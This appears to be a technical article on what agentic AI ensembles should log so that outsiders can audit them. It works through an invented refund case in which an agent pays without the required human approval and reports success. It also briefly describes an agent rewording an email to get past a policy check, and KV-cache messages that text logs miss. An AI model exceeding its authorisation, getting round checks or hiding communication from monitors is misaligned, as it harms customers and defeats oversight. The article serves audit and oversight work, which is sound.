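# Structured logs for evaluating agentic AI ensembles: workspace updates, selection decisions, tool calls and memory

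## Agentic ensembles and the outsiders who need their logs

An agentic AI ensemble is a group of components, most of which run on language models, that work on one task and share state or messages. One component may look up past cases, several may suggest what to do next, another may pick a suggestion, and an ordinary program may carry it out, all before a customer sees a reply. The organisation that runs the ensemble can inspect it while it works, but anyone outside has to rely on the record it leaves. A structured log is a record in which every entry has fixed fields, such as a time and an actor, that a program can read and check.

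*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agentic AI at least moderately within two years, but only 21% reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks of these systems, and the responsibility for them, depend on the whole sequence of steps rather than a single output. Yet it finds that the literature pays too little attention to what a system should record and how anyone could verify those records.

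### The parts of an ensemble

An agent is a language model that acts through tools and receives the results in a loop. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines agents more broadly, as any system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. The narrower definition is more useful for logging because each turn of the loop produces something to record.

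The scaffold is the ordinary program around the models that supplies prompts, tools, routing, limits and loops. A fault in the scaffold needs a different repair from a fault in a model. For example, a component that chooses between two proposals might be a language model or one line of code that takes the larger number.

The workspace is the shared state that components read and change during a run. Memory persists after a run ends, and later runs can retrieve from it. Text that moves from memory into the workspace therefore comes from another task, possibly one about a different person.

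In candidate selection, the ensemble chooses one answer, plan, action or next speaker from several. A tool call is an agent's request to run a function or an outside service, together with its arguments and result. The termination criterion is the condition that ends the run. Kirgis and colleagues list the agent's own judgment, a step limit, a timeout and a cost cap. The agent claims the work is finished only when it ends the run on its own judgment, so an outsider who reads the final answer also needs to know why the run ended.

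### One cycle of work

An ensemble works in cycles. Components read the workspace and propose actions, and a selector picks one. The ensemble carries out that action, often through a tool call, and writes the result back into the workspace. The run stops if it meets the termination criterion; otherwise, another cycle begins.

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) describes one such cycle step by step. An attention agent takes the current workspace and any new input, writes up to three search queries and retrieves matching items from long-term memory. A generator agent writes several numbered candidate thoughts. A critic agent gives each candidate an integer score from −5 to +5 and a comment of one or two sentences. A "meta" agent then picks the winner, adds a short rationale and outputs a tag that either starts another cycle or sends the winning thought on to become a reply. The scaffold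 adds the winner to the workspace. If the workspace exceeds a set size, the scaffold also saves extracts to long-term memory and overwrites the detailed text with a summary.

Nobody could reconstruct a run of this system from its final workspace, because the summary has replaced the earlier text and the losing candidates never entered the workspace. The critic's scores don't show which candidate won either, because Shang deliberately lets the meta agent treat them as advice and pick a candidate with a lower score. The earlier text, the losing candidates and the meta agent's choices can be recovered only if the system saves them during the run.

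Shang reports no experiments, so the paper shows what such a cycle could look like but not how well it works. The cycle also ends with only a reply, while an ensemble with tools can end one with a more consequential action, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

### Blackboards and global workspaces

The shared workspace is much older than language models. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it recognised connected speech in a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

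Its components were independent programs called knowledge sources. One proposed syllables, another proposed words, and another tried to parse word sequences into phrases. They communicated only through a common database, the blackboard, on which they wrote hypotheses with credibility ratings from 0 to 100. Each knowledge source had an action and a condition that specified when it could contribute. A scheduler computed a priority for every waiting action and ran the one with the highest priority. A module named STOP ended the run when it found a complete sentence with a high enough rating, or when the system had used up its resources. A modern ensemble follows the same cycle, with the addition of tools that act on the outside world.

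Erman and colleagues also printed what amounts to an early agent log, a step-by-step account of the system working out the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Each step has a number, the name of the knowledge source, the stimulus that triggered it and the action it took. Each hypothesis appears with its rating and the step that created it. To keep the account readable, they left out every action the scheduler never chose, every run of the rating module and the links between hypotheses. These omissions are reasonable in an article for a general audience, but they mean a reader can't tell from the printed account whether a better action was waiting in the queue.

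Global workspace designs are named after Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a stage of limited capacity. Whatever attention selects on that stage is broadcast to all of them at once. Shang builds on this theory and presents the global workspace as an advance over blackboards, but overstates the contrast, at least with the original blackboard system, Hearsay-II. Shang describes blackboards as passive stores that agents must keep polling, whereas Hearsay-II had a monitor that noticed changes to the blackboard and queued the programs that had registered an interest in them. Erman and colleagues remark that this replaced polling with interrupts. The remaining difference is that a blackboard holds many competing entries side by side, while a global workspace broadcasts only what has won selection.

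Several current systems coordinate language models through a blackboard. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built one for questions whose answers are somewhere in a large collection of files. A main agent posts a request without addressing it to anyone. Helper agents, each responsible for one cluster of files, assess whether they can answer, and another helper searches the web. The helpers post their answers to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that they do not influence one another. The main agent may take at most ten actions, and the run ends when it submits a program that computes the answer. On three benchmarks, the design raised end-to-end success by a relative 13% to 57% over the best competing method.

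Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, give more control to a central unit. This control unit, itself a language model, reads the blackboard and selects which agents act next. The run stops when a "decider" agent produces a solution or after four rounds. The system averaged 81.7% accuracy over six benchmarks, about one point above the best fixed-structure system in the comparison. A "cleaner" agent deletes messages it classes as useless or redundant. This matters for logging because, unless the system keeps a separate log, deleting a message also removes the evidence that other agents had read it.

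Researchers use the terms "blackboard" and "shared memory" inconsistently. *ARIADNE* (2026), which describes a blackboard-based system for writing programs, distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because a blackboard gradually accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results. For Salemi and colleagues, the difference is whether a coordinator assigns the tasks. Han and Zhang describe the public part of their blackboard as a shared memory. An outsider should ignore the label and ask which components can read the store, which can change it, and whether it survives the end of the run.

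### Logs, traces, transcripts and provenance

An event is the entry for one occurrence, with a type, a time, an actor and contents. A log is the stored sequence of events from a run. Engineers attach code that emits events at points in the running system called hooks. Wang and colleagues describe the result as semi-structured. The logging framework fixes some fields, such as the model's identifier and the type of operation, while user questions and model messages remain free text.

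Timestamps show the order of events but little about how they connect. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project for monitoring software, points out that logs usually lack context such as where a call came from. A trace adds this context by linking events to show which led to which. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation's start, end and usually its parent operation. OpenTelemetry uses context propagation to assemble spans into one trace even when different services generated them. A parent link shows that one operation took place within or because of another, but not that the text one operation returned determined what a model did next.

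Developers of language models often blur these terms. Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of a trial, including its outputs, tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. It is more useful to reserve "transcript" for the text that passes between users, models and tools, in order. Such a transcript can be complete and still lack a score that the scaffold computed but never included in a message.

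Anthropic draws a firm distinction between the transcript and the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. It often extends beyond a single run. For example, the trace of one afternoon's work on a request may contain a memory item that originated in a different request months earlier.

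### The refund case

Suppose an airline uses an ensemble to handle refund requests, and a human must approve any refund above 100 euros before it is issued. A customer asks for 180 euros. The run has nine events.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| e1 | A request for 180 euros enters the workspace |
| e2 | A memory search returns item m17, "refund approved by supervisor", which comes from another customer's case |
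| e3 | The ensemble copies m17 into the workspace |
| e4 | Proposal: refund, score 0.62 |
| e5 | Proposal: voucher, score 0.58 |
| e6 | Proposal: ask a human, score 0.41 |
| e7 | The ensemble selects the proposal with the highest score |
| e8 | The refund tool pays |
| e9 | The coordinator declares the task complete, under a limit of 30 events |

No one at the airline approved this refund. The approval in m17 was for a different customer, and the payment at e8 broke the rule.

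A log that records only outcomes shows a success, because the customer asked for 180 euros, the tool paid, and the coordinator closed the task well within its limit. The entry would look the same if a supervisor had approved the payment that morning. Real agents make similar mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier log analysis that found agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

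A fuller record can also mislead. Someone who read only the workspace text would see "refund approved by supervisor" before the payment and might well conclude that the airline had followed its rule. The provenance of m17 corrects that reading if the memory store recorded which case the item came from. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and likewise concluded that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence.

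Even if its provenance is known, m17 might have had no effect. The refund beat the voucher by 0.04, and the nine events do not show whether the refund would have won without the stray approval. We would need to run an experiment on the ensemble to find out.

### Who the outsiders are

The outsiders are people who have to judge a run, or a great many runs, without belonging to the organisation that operates the ensemble.

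An independent evaluator tests the ensemble and reports how well and how safely it performs. The refund is one of hundreds of runs, and the evaluator needs to find out how many of the apparent successes include a payment that should not have been made. The evaluator also needs to know exactly what input the agents received. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can be hard to reconstruct, because instructions come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model.

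Auditors start from a rule. For every payment above 100 euros in a given period, an auditor looks for an earlier human approval concerning the same customer. The log must include every payment for this check to work, so an auditor may want to compare it with the airline's bank statements. The ensemble's reasons for preferring a refund to a voucher hardly matter for this purpose.

Incident investigators start after someone has noticed a wrong payment. They work backwards from e8 to the selection at e7, then to the proposals and the workspace, and then to m17 and the case it came from, looking for the point where a check could have stopped the payment. They also look for other runs that retrieved m17, since it may have preceded other refunds. One well-documented run can show that a failure is possible, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety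 analysis. Estimating how often the failure occurs takes far more runs.

The regulator is more interested in the airline than in the run. It wants to know whether the airline had a working control on large refunds, would have discovered the breach on its own, and can produce records that officials can compare with those of other companies.

An affected customer usually has the narrowest question and the least practice in reading traces. The person who received the 180 euros may want to know whether the payment stands. If the ensemble had chosen the voucher, they would want to know why, and whether a human had looked at the request. The customer whose case produced m17 is also affected. They took no part in the run and may not know it happened, but could fairly ask why a note from their case ended up in a stranger's. The airline would have to disclose something about this second customer to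 answer the first in full.

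## Deciding which questions the log must answer

An organisation has to choose what to log before anyone knows which runs will go wrong. It can start from the questions outsiders are likely to ask and work back to the fields needed to answer them. For example, the airline's rule is that a human must approve any refund above 100 euros before payment. To check that the rule was followed, an auditor needs the amount, time and case of each payment, as well as the time and case of any approval and the person who gave it.

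A field belongs on this list if, without it, a run that follows the rule and a run that breaks it would leave the same log. If approvals have no time, the auditor can't distinguish a supervisor who approved the refund beforehand from one who signed it off the next morning. If they have no case number, the auditor could mistake m17, the stray note from another customer's case, for an approval of this refund. If they don't identify the approver, the auditor could mistake an agent's own claim that the refund is approved for a human decision. The auditor doesn't need the scores of the three proposals, though an incident investigator would.

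### Five parts of a verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from a single rule to a whole system. It defines a system as auditable if the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. According to the paper, a defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible for it, and what protects the record. Each part depends on a different property of the system, and each property has two metrics.

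| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions with any entry in the log. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields that those entries preserve |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the log shows. Gap burden: total steps or time in the missing phases |
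| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation to its determination |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: time needed to verify the whole record |

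The formal model in the appendix distinguishes the run from the log. A run consists of the components that took part and an ordered sequence of steps. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, such as its approval state. One function assigns each step to a phase, and another assigns it a chain of responsibility, from the component that carried it out back to the person or component that started it. The log consists of a sequence of entries, each a partial observation of one or more steps, and whatever mechanism protects those entries.

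Most of the metrics compare the log with the run, so nobody can compute them from the log alone. An outsider who sees two tool calls in a log can't tell whether the ensemble made two or twenty. An evaluator can compute these metrics in a test environment that keeps its own record of every step, and an auditor can partly check the log by comparing logged payments with bank statements. The decidability rate is easier to compute because it depends only on the rules and the log.

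### Scoring a log of the refund

Nian and colleagues count tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations between agents as policy-relevant actions. The invented refund run has two of these, the memory search at e2 and the payment at e8. Suppose reconstructing either one takes five fields: the tool's name, the caller, the time, the arguments and the result. The airline's log has an entry for each call, so its action coverage rate is 2/2 = 1. Each entry omits the arguments but includes the other four fields, so the log's record fidelity is (4/5 + 4/5)/2 = 0.8.

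These scores are high, but the log would be nearly useless to the auditor. The refund amount is in the call's arguments, and without them nobody can tell whether the payment exceeded 100 euros if the result is only "success". The customer's request for 180 euros at e1 doesn't settle this, because an agent can pay a different amount. Record fidelity gives every field the same weight, so losing the amount lowers the score no more than losing the tool's name.

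Fidelity also excludes actions that have no entry. A log with a full entry for the payment and none for the memory search would have a coverage rate of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so the two metrics should be reported together.

For lifecycle coverage, a phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of the same kind. The refund run has six phases: intake (e1), retrieval (e2 and e3), proposal (e4 to e6), selection (e7), payment (e8) and closing (e9). If the log omits either the selection phase or the proposal phase, phase coverage is 5/6, or about 0.83, but the gap burden is one step for selection and three for proposal.

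Nian and colleagues illustrate the importance of phases with an agent that tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log records only a database query and a sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

Phase coverage counts only phases that took place. The refund run had no approval phase, so its log can score a perfect 1 with no record of approval. The log would look the same if a supervisor had approved the payment by telephone and nobody had recorded the call. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that systems may need explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase.

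Attribution completeness counts a chain only if the log identifies every member. Suppose the chain behind the payment runs from the refund tool to the coordinator that called it, then to the agent that proposed the refund, and finally to the customer. If the log identifies only the tool and the coordinator, the payment adds nothing to attribution completeness, but it enters the average chain depth as a 2. If the log identifies the tool and the customer but not the coordinator or the proposing agent, the recovered chain stops at the tool and has a depth of 1.

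The memory item m17 isn't in this chain because nobody delegated anything to it. When several components shape an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph in which a link means one component's output influenced another's action. The nine events in the refund run don't show whether m17 influenced the payment.

### One missing field

The framework covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against recorded fields. Checking a log against such a rule has three possible results: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable because the log lacks the necessary information. Nian and colleagues show in Proposition 1 how a single omission can make a rule undecidable.

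Let F be the set of fields a rule requires, and let R be the set of fields the log preserves about any step that could help decide the rule. For the refund rule, those steps are payments and approvals. Under the proposition, the rule is undecidable if F contains a field missing from R.

A rule is decidable only if every field in F is also in R, so if R lacks any field in F, the log is not enough to decide the rule. This result follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues say that it is not deep.

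The test with two imagined runs gives a stronger reason to believe it. If a compliant run and a violating run differ only in the missing field, their logs are identical. A checking program will return the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

A missing field affects every rule that needs it. If the airline's log has no approval field, it may be impossible to check any of the airline's rules on large refunds, fee waivers and changes to bank details. Logging more events without that field would not help.

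The result for the 180-euro refund depends on what the entry for the payment contains:

| Approval field in the entry for e8 | Result for the rule on large refunds |
|---|---|
| No such field | Undecidable |
| Present and empty | Violated |
| Points to m17 | Violated if the log shows which case m17 belongs to; otherwise undecidable |

An empty approval field proves a violation only if it reliably means that nobody approved the payment. If staff often leave the field blank, a supervisor may have approved the payment and forgotten to fill it in. It is safer for the scaffold to check for an approval at every payment and write "none" when it doesn't find one.

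The reverse of the proposition doesn't hold, because a log can contain every required field and still not be enough to check the rule. For example, amounts and approvals might appear only in separate entries. All the fields would then be in R, but the auditor couldn't match any payment to its approval.

The proposition is also too strict for rules with a condition. A refund of 40 euros complies with the airline's rule whether or not anyone approved it, but the proposition, taken literally, makes this run undecidable too, because approval is one of the rule's required fields. A sensible checker would look for an approval only if the refund exceeded 100 euros.

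### Counting the rules a log can settle

Suppose the airline logs all nine events with their arguments and records which case each memory item came from, but the log still has no approval field. An auditor applies four rules.

| Rule | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 100 euros need prior human approval | No approval field | Undecidable |
| A refund may not exceed the amount the customer requested | 180 euros requested, 180 euros paid | Complied |
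| Memory items from another customer's case may not enter the workspace | m17 comes from another customer's case | Violated |
| A run must end within 30 events | Nine events | Complied |

The auditor can use the log to determine whether the ensemble followed three of the four rules, so the decidability rate is 3/4 = 0.75. The violated rule about memory counts towards the rate because the rate measures what the auditor can determine from the log, not whether the ensemble followed the rules. Adding an explicit approval field would raise the rate to 1 and the number of known violations from one to two. If the airline instead stopped logging the tool arguments, the auditor would no longer know how much the airline had paid, and the rate would fall to 0.5.

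A rate can also improve while the log stays the same. If the airline added sixteen rules as easy to check as the event limit, the rate would be 19/20 = 0.95, and the rule on large refunds would still be undecidable.

Later analysis can sometimes recover information that nobody logged, but only if it left a trace elsewhere. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent generates it, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units of text that models process, to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it attributed about 22% to 24% correctly, while the comparison methods got at most about 4%. They don't claim that the method can check policies. It could help establish which agent wrote "refund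 approved", but not whether a supervisor had approved the refund.

### What existing systems record

The missing approval field is a realistic example. Wang and colleagues compared 16 studies of agent logging and found that the systems commonly record inputs, results, execution context and runtime figures such as time and cost, but fewer record the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that govern it.

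The comparison uses fairly strict definitions. A log that contains only the time and status of a tool call doesn't count as recording inputs and results. A log counts as recording reasoning only if it contains explicit reasoning, such as a plan or a rationale, in addition to prompts and responses. It counts as recording permissions only if it shows what the agents were allowed to do, as well as who they were.

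Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how easy each kind of information is to obtain. A wrapper around a tool call can copy the arguments and result, but reasoning and permissions enter the log only if someone designs the system to expose them and connect them to the action. The exceptions include AgentTrace, a logging framework that stores reasoning alongside operations, and a design by Vispute and colleagues in which a step can hold the agent's intent, observations, inferences, evidence and changes of plan. For permissions, Wang and colleagues cite a gateway by Mishra and colleagues that links actions across agents and outside tools to the authorisation behind them.

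With typical logging, then, an auditor could probably check the airline's event limit and the size of the refund, but not the approval. Even a system that records permissions might not be enough, because the survey's category includes standing permissions, such as which data an agent may access. A record that the coordinator may use the refund tool doesn't show that a supervisor approved this particular payment.

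Records of connections between agents are also patchy. A log may describe in detail what two agents did but not record that one handed the task to the other. Some systems address this by recording messages or delegation identifiers, but Wang and colleagues found no consistent practice.

The survey covers published research and excludes industrial documentation that lacks technical and empirical detail. Commercial products may therefore record either more or less than these 16 systems do.

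### Finding the smallest sufficient log

Wang and colleagues argue that whether a log is sufficient depends on the task rather than on the size of the trace or the number of its fields, so recording more of everything may not fill these gaps. The airline could keep every prompt and response from the refund run and still have no record of whether a supervisor approved it. Later inference can't fill every gap either. Watson, one of the surveyed tools, reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the agent never produced that text during the run.

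Wang and colleagues propose that future work look for the smallest set of evidence sufficient for a given purpose. Researchers would withhold different types of records and see how the analysis changes, to separate essential records from those that matter only under certain conditions and those that are redundant. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment.

An evaluator could test this by removing fields from the logs of refund runs whose correct answers are already known. The amount paid is essential for checking whether a human approved each large refund. The three proposals are redundant, because removing them never changes the answer. The source of a memory item is conditional, because it matters only when text about an approval came from memory, as m17 did. The proposals become essential when an investigator wants to know how the refund was chosen.

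Withholding one type of record at a time can give the wrong answer when two types contain the same information. If the amount appears both in the tool's arguments and in a confirmation from the bank, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem redundant. An airline that dropped both would lose the amount. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but ten types of record have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

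Structural policies rarely need such an experiment, because the required fields are clear from the wording of the rule. Withholding records is more useful for questions without an exact rule, such as which agent introduced an error, but the result applies only to the questions and failures tested. If the airline discarded losing proposals because no current rule mentions them, it could explain little to a customer who later asked why they had received a voucher instead of a refund.

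Privacy is also a good reason not to log everything. Prompts, memory items and tool arguments often contain personal data, and a larger log exposes more of it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They mention redaction and selective recording as possible remedies but don't establish which methods would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

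### Untested parts of the framework

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds the deployer sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how quick, deep or resource-intensive an audit would be. The paper gives no empirical guidance on setting the thresholds, which Nian and colleagues list as a limitation.

This gives a deployer a lot of freedom. If the airline set its decidability threshold at 0.75 and met the other six, it could call the refund run auditable even though nobody could check whether the run followed the rule on large refunds. Nian and colleagues' stricter condition for accountability requires a definite answer for every relevant rule. Outsiders would do better to adopt that condition and name the rules that must be checkable from the log than to accept an overall rate.

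The case for exactly five dimensions is also informal, and Nian and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof of completeness. They argue that other candidates either reduce to one of the five, as timeliness does to detection latency, or limit how an audit may be designed, as privacy does. Their argument depends heavily on the form of verdict they start from, which suits an auditor with an exact rule but leaves out why an ensemble preferred a refund to a voucher. The metrics also exclude rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer.

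Nian and colleagues argue that the public software falls short, based on a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. They used Agent Audit, a tool from their own group that inspects source code without running it. The tool reported 617 findings, classing 269 as critical and placing 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from a language model.

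These findings measure security, as Nian and colleagues say, and they treat security as a prerequisite for auditability. They argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, but I don't think that follows.

A refund tool that accepts any amount a model supplies is insecure, but the scaffold can still log that amount accurately, while a tool with strict input checks may log nothing. The scan therefore can't show how any of the six projects would score on the five dimensions.

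Raw totals from such scans may also overstate the number of real problems. A later version of the same tool produced 680 findings in a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and its automatic triage classed 615 of them, about 90%, as likely false positives. Most of these reflected OpenClaw's deliberate approach to trusting plugins. The proportion may differ for the six projects.

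A direct test would run an ensemble in an environment that independently records every step, then score the ensemble's own log against that record. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and would be stronger if other groups replicated it.

### The Auditability Card

For immediate use, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure with one question for each dimension and a sixth about missing logs. The airline in the invented case might fill it in as follows:

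| Question | The airline's answer |
|---|---|
| What policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Memory searches and refund payments, with arguments and results |
| Which execution phases does the record cover? | Intake, retrieval, proposal, selection, payment and closing; no marker for a missing approval |
| What policies can a program check? | Requested amount, source of memory items and event limit; not prior approval |
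| What responsibility chain is available? | The refund tool and the coordinator, but not the agent that proposed the refund |
| What protects the record from modification? | Nothing; staff can edit entries |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | Staff consult bank statements, which show payments but not approvals |

An auditor who read this card before the 180-euro payment would know that nobody could check the rule on large refunds. Nian and colleagues want papers that claim an agent is safe or ready for deployment to include such a card, and benchmarks to require one. They also suggest that agent frameworks generate part of it automatically from their settings.

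The paper's example is a partial card for Aegis, a tool that checks tool calls before they run and comes from the same group. According to the card, Aegis captures only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover missing logs. The card relies on the organisation's description of its own system, so an outsider should also ask for the log of a sample run and try to apply the listed rules to it.

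## Recording changes to the shared workspace and to memory

To judge a decision, an outsider needs to know what information was available at the time to the component that made it, which the final workspace doesn't show. The airline can fix this by giving the workspace a version number that increases with every change. For each change, it should log the new version number, the time, the component responsible, the change itself and the version that component had read before writing.

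The workspace version an agent read is easy to leave out of a log, but timestamps can't replace it. In the invented refund run, the customer's request at e1 creates version 1 of the workspace, and copying in m17, the stray approval note, at e3 creates version 2. Suppose the agent that proposes asking a human reads version 1 and takes several seconds, so its proposal arrives after e3. A reader with only the timestamps could wrongly infer that the agent had seen m17 in the workspace, but the version number shows that it hadn't.

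A component may also receive only part of a version, because the scaffold often selects a few passages for the prompt. The log should therefore contain the exact prompt as well, though even this may not capture everything a model receives. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) describes systems in which an agent sends another model a short visible message along with its full KV cache, the internal state it has computed from the text it has processed. A text log would contain the message but not the cache.

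### Simultaneous writes

Components that work in parallel can change the same workspace entry from the same starting version. Suppose two of the airline's agents both read version 2. One sets the field "approval" to "given", and the other sets it to "needed". If the scaffold keeps only the last write to arrive, the workspace holds a single value and no sign of the disagreement. The log shows the conflict only if it records each write separately, with the version it started from. The log should also record whether the scaffold rejected, merged or overwrote a write, and keep any value it discarded.

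LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected components, treats such a conflict as an error by default. LangChain, the company behind the framework, explains on its page *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* that developers can avoid the error by defining a reducer, a function that combines the values. A reducer that appends both values to a list lets an outsider see the disagreement, which would be hidden if the reducer kept only the last value.

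### Snapshots, differences and events

A system can store the history of its workspace by saving a full snapshot after every update, or only the difference from the previous version. With event sourcing, it instead saves the operations in order, such as "add m17 to the notes", and rebuilds any version by applying them again. This requires the code that carried out the operations, whereas a generic program can apply a difference because it describes the change to the stored text.

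Suppose components update a 160 kB workspace 500 times, and each update changes about 2 kB.

| Method | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot after every update | 500 × 160 kB | 80 MB |
| Difference for every update | 500 × 2 kB | 1 MB |
| Differences, plus a snapshot every 100 updates | 1 MB + 5 × 160 kB | 1.8 MB |

Both methods that use differences also need a copy of the starting workspace, another 160 kB if it begins at full size.

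Snapshots are the simplest to read because every version is stored in full. With differences alone, an investigator who wants version 450 has to apply 450 of them, and one damaged difference can spoil every later version. Adding periodic snapshots takes up another 0.8 MB but reduces both problems. The investigator starts from the snapshot of version 400 and applies 50 differences, and a damaged difference affects at most 99 versions before the next snapshot.

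Snapshots take up much more space if the workspace keeps growing. Suppose it starts empty and gains 2 kB with each update. After 500 updates, the workspace is 1 MB, but the snapshots take up 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 250,500 kB, or about 250 MB. LangChain says it introduced differences because lists of messages and files keep getting longer and every snapshot repeats everything before it.

Event sourcing works only if applying the same events always gives the same state. LangChain requires this of reducers whose updates LangGraph stores separately, and adds that the grouping of updates must not matter. If xs and ys are consecutive batches of updates, then

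reducer(reducer(state, xs), ys) = reducer(state, xs + ys).

A reducer that keeps only the best proposal from each batch would break this rule. Suppose the refund (0.62) and the voucher (0.58) arrive together, followed by the proposal to ask a human (0.41). The workspace then contains the refund and the proposal to ask a human. If an investigator replays all three as one batch, only the refund remains, so the rebuilt workspace doesn't match the original.

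Language models cause a similar problem, since running one again may produce different text. If a model summarised the notes, the event has to include the summary as well as the instruction to write it.

### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph calls its components "nodes" and the fields of its shared state "channels". Nodes run in super-steps, and those due in the same super-step may run in parallel. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that the framework can save a checkpoint at the end of each super-step. Each checkpoint contains the state, the nodes due next, the step number, the time, what each node wrote and a link to the previous checkpoint. A graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: one for the empty state, one for the user's input and one after each node.

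The stored format, documented in LangChain's *Checkpoint*, also includes a version number for each channel and a list of the versions each node has seen. LangGraph uses this list to decide which nodes to run next. The list could also help an outsider establish whether a node ran before or after m17 entered the state, but it doesn't show how much of a channel the node put into a model's prompt.

LangGraph's newer option for channels that grow, which is still in beta, resembles the approach in the third row of the table. The default in LangChain's *DeltaChannel* is one full snapshot every 100 updates, or after 5,000 super-steps for channels that rarely change. To read a version between snapshots, LangGraph walks back through earlier checkpoints and replays the stored writes through the reducer.

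Checkpoints exist mainly so that developers can resume and debug a run, and they leave gaps for an outsider:

- In the "exit" mode, LangGraph saves the state only when a run finishes, fails or pauses for a human. The airline might then have one checkpoint in which m17 and the payment both appear, with nothing to show how the state developed. The "async" mode can lose checkpoints in a crash. The "sync" mode writes each checkpoint before the next step starts, so it suits an audit best.
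- A person can edit the state and have LangGraph treat the edit as coming from a chosen node. The checkpoint's metadata labels it as an update, but none of the documented fields names the person.
- Long-term memory is in a separate store. skills.sh's *langgraph-persistence*, a guide for developers, distinguishes this store from the checkpoint history. A checkpoint would therefore contain m17 once the ensemble had copied it into the workspace, but not the search that found it, unless a node also wrote the search results into the state.

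The "replay" function doesn't fill these gaps. It loads an old checkpoint and runs the later nodes again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. An investigator who replayed the refund run from just before e8 could pay the customer a second time.

### Summaries that replace the original text

Scaffolds often summarise older parts of the workspace, as Shang's does, because models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose the workspace contains "m17, from case C-118: refund approved by supervisor", and a model shortens it to "A supervisor has approved the refund." The shorter version appears to describe the current case, and every component that runs afterwards receives it.

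If the log keeps only the summary, an investigator can't tell whether the false approval came from memory, from the customer or from the model that wrote the summary. If it keeps only the original, the investigator might wrongly conclude that later agents ignored the case number, which they could no longer see. The log needs both texts, the model and prompt that produced the summary, and the versions of the workspace before and after the change.

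This takes little space if the log already contains every earlier update, because the entry for the summary can point to the previous version instead of copying it. Pointing to the previous version no longer saves space if the airline deletes old updates once it has a summary.

### Records of memory reads and writes

For each memory search, the log should contain the query, any filter limiting whose items can be returned, and every item returned, with its revision, rank and score. It should also contain the text that entered the prompt, because the scaffold may use only three of ten returned items and may reword those three.

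*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, recommends recording each written item's source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, the confidence and the update history. It also recommends distinguishing raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. Without this information, a later reader can check only what the item's text claims.

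The refund case requires one more field for the item's scope, meaning the customer or case it applies to. Even if the note in m17 is accurate and comes from a reliable source, it doesn't apply to anyone else's refund.

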